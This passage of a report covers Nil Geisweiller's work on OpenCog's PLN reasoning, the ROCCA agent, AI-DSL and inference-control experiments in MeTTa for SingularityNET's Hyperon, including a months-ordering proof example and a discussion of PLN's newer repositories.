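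Mining whole plans directly would be much harder, because the computation and observations needed grow exponentially with plan length. PLN instead joins short rules into longer ones, using a version of deduction that keeps track of time. This produced the plan of going to the key, then the house, then the diamonds. The plan had a strength of 0.833, because some actions could fail, and a confidence of only 0.005.

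In the next 50 steps, the agent uses what it has learned. It uses the method from the 2018 paper to combine all the plans that fit its situation, then chooses between actions by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one random value from each action's probability curve and taking the action with the highest draw. Suppose one action has a strength of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, and another has a strength of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.1. The second action has the higher strength, but its curve is so wide that the first gets the higher draw about one time in four. As the agent learns more, the curves narrow and it experiments less.

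The agent collected a total reward of about 5 in the random phase and two to four times as much after learning. This shows that mining and reasoning could together produce a working plan. But the task was easy, since the agent had already collected several diamonds by acting at random. Geisweiller and Yusuf did not compare the agent with another learning method and left a rigorous evaluation for a later paper. They also warn that the agent will slow down as its memory fills, and that it does not yet learn to improve its own reasoning, though this was the main reason for building it this way.

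### The "unworkable" verdict

By January 2025, OpenCog's code page listed PLN, the URE and MOSES among its "fossils". The page describes them as "educational and fun" but says they "turned out to be unworkable". The text is unsigned, but Linas Vepstas, whom the page lists as the contact for volunteers and customers, may have written it.

The page doesn't explain the verdict either. One short passage covers about ten projects, including robot software and a language parser, which could have failed for different reasons. According to the passage, the experiments also validated some design ideas, and parts of them are worth salvaging.

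For PLN and the URE, the most likely complaint is that reasoning was too slow and too hard to steer. ROCCA needed hours to learn from 50 steps in a tiny world, and Geisweiller and Yusuf acknowledge its "current inefficiencies". Five years after the 2018 paper, inference control that learns from experience was still a goal. "Unworkable" is reasonable if it means a poor foundation for a general system, but too strong if it means that the software could not do the job at all, since ROCCA did find a working plan.

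Geisweiller and other developers have since rebuilt PLN in MeTTa, the language of Hyperon. They evidently still think the theory is worth pursuing, but starting again would also make sense if the old code could not be developed further. Whether PLN can work at scale depends on whether the new version can control its search better than the URE did.

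## SingularityNET, Hyperon and reasoning in MeTTa

Geisweiller joined SingularityNET between July 2016 and June 2019, judging by the committee lists of an annual AGI conference. The proceedings edited by Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016) list Novamente as Geisweiller's only affiliation. Those edited by Hammer and colleagues three years later list the OpenCog Foundation, the SingularityNET Foundation and Novamente. Goertzel became SingularityNET's chief executive in June 2017, which makes a later date in that period more likely. The list in Goertzel, Panov and colleagues (2020) still includes Novamente, so Geisweiller may have worked for both companies, or the entry may have been out of date.

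Geisweiller's latest job title that can be roughly dated is "AI Researcher, SingularityNET", in the Project Catalyst funding proposal *An AI Domain Specific Language*. The proposal schedules work from March to September and a product launch in the last quarter of 2022, so the team probably wrote it in late 2021 or early 2022. Geisweiller was still publishing on OpenCog in 2023, when the ROCCA paper came out. No later source gives their position, and no 2026 news about them has turned up, so their current role is unconfirmed.

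No dated public statement by Geisweiller on AGI, its safety or its governance has turned up either. Goertzel has written about all three, but his views are not evidence of Geisweiller's.

### Checking that AI services fit together

The proposed language was called AI-DSL. A customer of SingularityNET's marketplace would describe a problem, and software would find and connect the services needed to solve it. This requires descriptions precise enough for a program to check. The developers experimented with Idris, a programming language in which a type can state a property of the data, such as "a list of exactly three numbers". If one service returns two numbers and the next needs three, the type checker rejects the combination before anyone runs it.

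The readme of *AI-DSL*, a repository under Geisweiller's account, summarises two phases of work. The first, which ended with a technical report in May 2021, covered simple arithmetic services and properties such as cost and performance. In the second, which ended in October 2022, the developers wrote three standard machine-learning algorithms in Idris and proved a "descending property" for each, presumably that the error falls as the algorithm runs. They also tried to generate programs automatically from descriptions of what the programs should do.

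The readme calls the work "mostly exploratory". The summary doesn't mention the fake-news warning application promised in the proposal. Geisweiller's share of the work is unclear because the summary names no authors and the proposal also lists Matthew Iklé, Sam Roberti and Deborah Duong.

In a language like Idris, a theorem can also be a type, and a proof is a program of that type. Finding a proof is therefore much like finding a combination of services that does what the customer asked for. Hyperon's reasoning code uses the same idea.

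### Why Hyperon needed its own language

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenCog Classic had become hard to scale and use by about 2020. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a deep-learning library, but OpenCog was so much slower than the neural networks that the combination was inefficient. Several developers decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch.

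Hyperon's main new component is MeTTa. Linas Vepstas wrote a pattern matcher for OpenCog Classic that found atoms of a given shape and gradually grew into a programming framework. Hyperon has a simpler matcher and puts the program logic in MeTTa, a separate language built around it.

Suppose the AtomSpace holds `(is-a kestrel falcon)`, `(is-a falcon bird)` and `(is-a bird animal)`. In MeTTa, one line can apply the rule that joins two such facts:

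`!(match &self (, (is-a $x $y) (is-a $y $z)) (is-a $x $z))`

Here `&self` is the AtomSpace that holds the program, and names with a dollar sign are variables. The comma means that the query must match two facts with the same value of `$y`. The query returns both *a kestrel is a bird* and *a falcon is an animal*, because MeTTa returns every match.

MeTTa programs are atoms, so a program can look up its own rules and rewrite them. These rules can include PLN's truth-value formulas, which OpenCog Classic could not inspect.

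Potapov says Hyperon was not made a Python library mainly because the system cannot inspect Python code as knowledge. The logic programming language Prolog already has pattern matching, but he considered it too tied to one style of reasoning. Existing graph databases could not match patterns when both the query and the stored fact contained variables. MeTTa can, so it can answer a question about Socrates directly from a stored rule such as *if x is human, x is mortal*.

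Goertzel had misgivings about creating a language at all. In the 1990s he concluded that AGI researchers should avoid doing so, because many of them found 30 years later that they had spent their careers on programming languages. He argues that this time the developers had already built several prototypes and knew what they needed. This is reasonable, but a new language still meant rewriting the old reasoning software.

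MeTTa's flexibility also makes programs harder to read and easier to break. It has no special keyword for defining a function, and programmers can rename almost anything. One developer had used the comma to mean a pair of items, and that code stopped working when the matcher's developers gave the comma its present meaning. In *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, Goertzel (2021) intended most programmers to work in smaller, specialised languages built on top of MeTTa, which could hide some of these difficulties.

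The ASI Alliance, a partnership that includes the SingularityNET Foundation, has since unveiled a first alpha version of Hyperon at the Web Summit in Lisbon.

### What can be credited to Geisweiller

The 2023 overview does not list Geisweiller among its 14 authors. This is little evidence about their contribution, because according to a footnote, the author list is not a list of Hyperon's creators and omits some major contributors. The overview cites Geisweiller and Yusuf's work on ROCCA.

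ROCCA is also the clearest link between Geisweiller's earlier work and Hyperon. Coindar's *SingularityNET to Hold Live Stream on YouTube on May 7th* announced a session on recreating the agent in Hyperon, which would require porting forward and backward chaining, PLN and pattern mining. The announcement doesn't name a speaker.

Much of the chaining work is in TrueAGI's *Chaining MeTTa Module* repository. When Roman Treutlein copied it, it had 72 commits and only a few experiments. The main version has 351 commits and covers several kinds of chaining, a PLN prototype and inference control. An unnamed author, writing in the first person, credits Treutlein with one chainer and Hedra Seid Yusuf with a module for chaining in both directions.

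That author could well be Geisweiller. Yusuf was Geisweiller's co-author on the ROCCA paper, and Geisweiller had worked on inference control for years. In January 2018, Goertzel sent Geisweiller, Potapov and others ideas for guiding PLN by sketching proofs (Goertzel, 2018, *inference sketching as a means of inference control*), and mentioned that Geisweiller was then building rule-based inference into the pattern miner. But other people at SingularityNET and TrueAGI shared these interests, and no commit record confirms who wrote the chainer or the experiments with it. The chainer and experiments are important for understanding the project Geisweiller worked on, but this evidence is not enough to credit Geisweiller with them.

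### A chainer that returns proofs

The readme of *Inference Control Experiments*, part of the chaining repository, describes a backward chainer that fits in a few lines of MeTTa. A query has the form `(: proof theorem)`, and either part can contain blanks. If the proof is blank, the chainer searches for one. If both parts are complete, it checks whether the proof is valid. If the proof is partly filled in and the theorem is blank, it can work as a forward chainer.

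The main test problem is the order of the months, where *x ≼ y* means that *x* is the same month as *y* or comes before it. The knowledge base has an axiom for each pair of neighbouring months, such as *Feb ≼ Mar*. It also has reflexivity (*x ≼ x*), transitivity (if *x ≼ y* and *y ≼ z*, then *x ≼ z*) and a shortcut for January (*Jan ≼ x* for every month *x*).

To prove *Feb ≼ Apr*, the chainer first tries the base case, which looks for a ready-made proof in the knowledge base. It finds none because the months aren't neighbours. The recursive step then splits the problem into finding a rule that leads from some premise to *Feb ≼ Apr* and finding a proof of that premise.

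Each rule in this chainer takes one premise. Transitivity needs two, so its rule takes *x ≼ y* and returns a second rule, which takes *y ≼ z* and returns *x ≼ z*. The chainer therefore has to split the problem twice before it reaches transitivity. It must then find a month *y* such that *Feb ≼ y* and *y ≼ Apr*. The axioms FM (*Feb ≼ Mar*) and MA (*Mar ≼ Apr*) supply March, and the answer is the whole proof, `((Trans FM) MA)`.

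Longer proofs quickly become a problem. Getting from January to December takes either the one shortcut or eleven neighbouring-month axioms joined by ten uses of transitivity. The axioms can be grouped in 16,796 ways, all proving the same thing. Reflexivity adds to the problem because a proof can include any number of pointless steps from June to June.

The simplest remedy is to limit depth, the number of times the chainer may split a problem inside another split. Getting from June to November takes five axioms, which can be grouped in 14 ways. Only five of these groupings fit within a depth limit of five, but the chainer can also add pointless reflexive steps, which brings the number of possible proofs to 154. A limit of four leaves one proof, but nobody knows the right limit before finding the proof.

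### Four attempts to steer the search

The readme describes four experiments in pruning this search. In the first, which used a different knowledge base, a programmer wrote a test for when to abandon a branch, and the chainer ran it wherever the search could branch. Such a test could reproduce an ordinary depth limit, and a more specific one could find proofs sooner. The second experiment did the same for the months.

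The third replaced the programmer's test with a control theory, a separate set of rules about when to stop. At each branch, the chainer called another chainer to look for a proof that it should stop. If this worked, the system could use reasoning to guide its own reasoning, which had long been one of OpenCog's aims.

It failed because MeTTa could not easily examine an unfinished proof without changing it. For example, a rule might be to stop whenever a query starts with January. The rule should not apply to the unfinished query *y ≼ Dec*, because *y* is still blank and could be any month. But MeTTa's matching fills blanks on both sides, so it sets *y* to January and the rule applies. The control theory needed to treat the query as a quotation, which can be examined without filling in its blanks. MeTTa had no suitable way to do this, and adding one was beyond the scope of the experiment.

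The fourth experiment worked around the problem. The chainer now had to prove that it should continue, and it consulted the control theory only after a match had filled in some of the blanks. It also carried along the original theorem, so the rules could take the overall goal into account:

| Theorem to prove | What the search may use |
|---|---|
| A month and itself | Reflexivity |
| January and any month | The January shortcut |
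| Any other pair | Transitivity and the neighbouring-month axioms, except January's |

For January to December, these rules leave only one proof, the shortcut. For June to November, they remove the reflexive steps, leaving 5 of the 154 proofs at a depth limit of five.

The readme reports a "many fold" speed-up on hard theorems but none on easy ones. This makes sense, because an easy search has few useless branches to remove, while checking each step takes time. The readme gives no running times, so it is hard to know how large the gains were or at what difficulty they began to exceed the time spent checking.

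The bigger limitation is that someone who already knew the best proofs wrote the control rules. The experiment shows that a MeTTa program can use such rules to guide its own search, which is useful, but not that it can find good rules itself. According to the readme, the setup greatly oversimplifies the task.

It also lists several possible improvements. The chainer currently retrieves every match and then discards many, so retrieving only the promising ones would be better. Sending every step through one central check is slow and prevents different parts of the search from running at the same time. Greg Meredith, who worked on MeTTa's formal semantics, compared this to a "global police".

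The most ambitious suggestion is for the system to learn control rules from experience, using PLN, pattern mining or program evolution. Geisweiller had proposed something similar in 2018. If the same knowledge base covered both the problem and the search, getting better at solving problems could also make the system better at guiding its search. None of the four experiments tested this.

*Iterative Chaining Experiments*, in the same repository, instead saves intermediate results. A search that has proved *Jun ≼ Aug* would not have to prove it again for every larger proof that uses it. But saving results doesn't show the search which result to look for next.

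### Two versions of PLN in MeTTa

PLN now has two MeTTa repositories. TrueAGI's *Experimental PLN for Hyperon* continues the older style of work. It contains experiments with chaining and truth-value formulas, brainstorming notes, and ideas for using PLN to predict the next word in a text. Its readme lists no authors and refers readers to the other repository for more dependable software.

The experimental repository also contains a manuscript on nuPLN, which is meant to give PLN complete mathematical foundations based on "a global universal distribution". A universal distribution, like Solomonoff's operator induction, gives more weight to short programs. The word "global" suggests that nuPLN would use one such distribution for all statements.

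This could help with the independence assumption in PLN's deduction rule, because one distribution over all statements would at least make clear where such an assumption comes from and when it is reasonable. It would not supply missing facts, such as where the wildlife park keeps its penguins. No program can calculate a universal distribution exactly, so a practical version would need approximations.

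The manuscript's reliance on Solomonoff recalls Geisweiller's 2018 paper, but that isn't enough to identify its author. nuPLN isn't the only attempt at new foundations for PLN. According to *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* (2024), Hyperon's developers were also formalising PLN with category theory, type theory and paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

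The newer repository, TrueAGI's *Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN)*, is more practical. It labels the evidence behind each statement to detect when two conclusions rest on the same observations. Otherwise, a survey of ten birds that supported a conclusion through two lines of reasoning could be counted as a survey of twenty.

The library limits the number of search steps and the number of statements waiting in a queue, and it processes statements with higher confidence first. These limits keep the work manageable, but confidence is a poor measure of relevance. If the question is whether a kestrel is an animal, a well-supported fact about squares could go ahead of a less certain fact about falcons. The control theory in the month experiment did take the question into account, but only through rules someone had written for that problem.

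This library runs on PeTTa, a program that translates MeTTa into Prolog. Patrick Hammer designed PeTTa and developed it with Peter Isaev and a SingularityNET team, according to his *MeTTa language transpiler*. There is no documented link between Geisweiller and PeTTa. Potapov had rejected Prolog as the language for Hyperon, but it turned out to run MeTTa well because Prolog's developers had spent decades making logical searches fast.

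Hammer measured PeTTa as at least 500 times faster, on average, than Hyperon's experimental Rust interpreter, which lacks most optimisations. That is a big improvement, but it adds only limited depth to a search that keeps branching. In the same time, a program that is 500 times faster can search five levels deeper if each level triples the work, but only two levels deeper if each level multiplies the work by ten.
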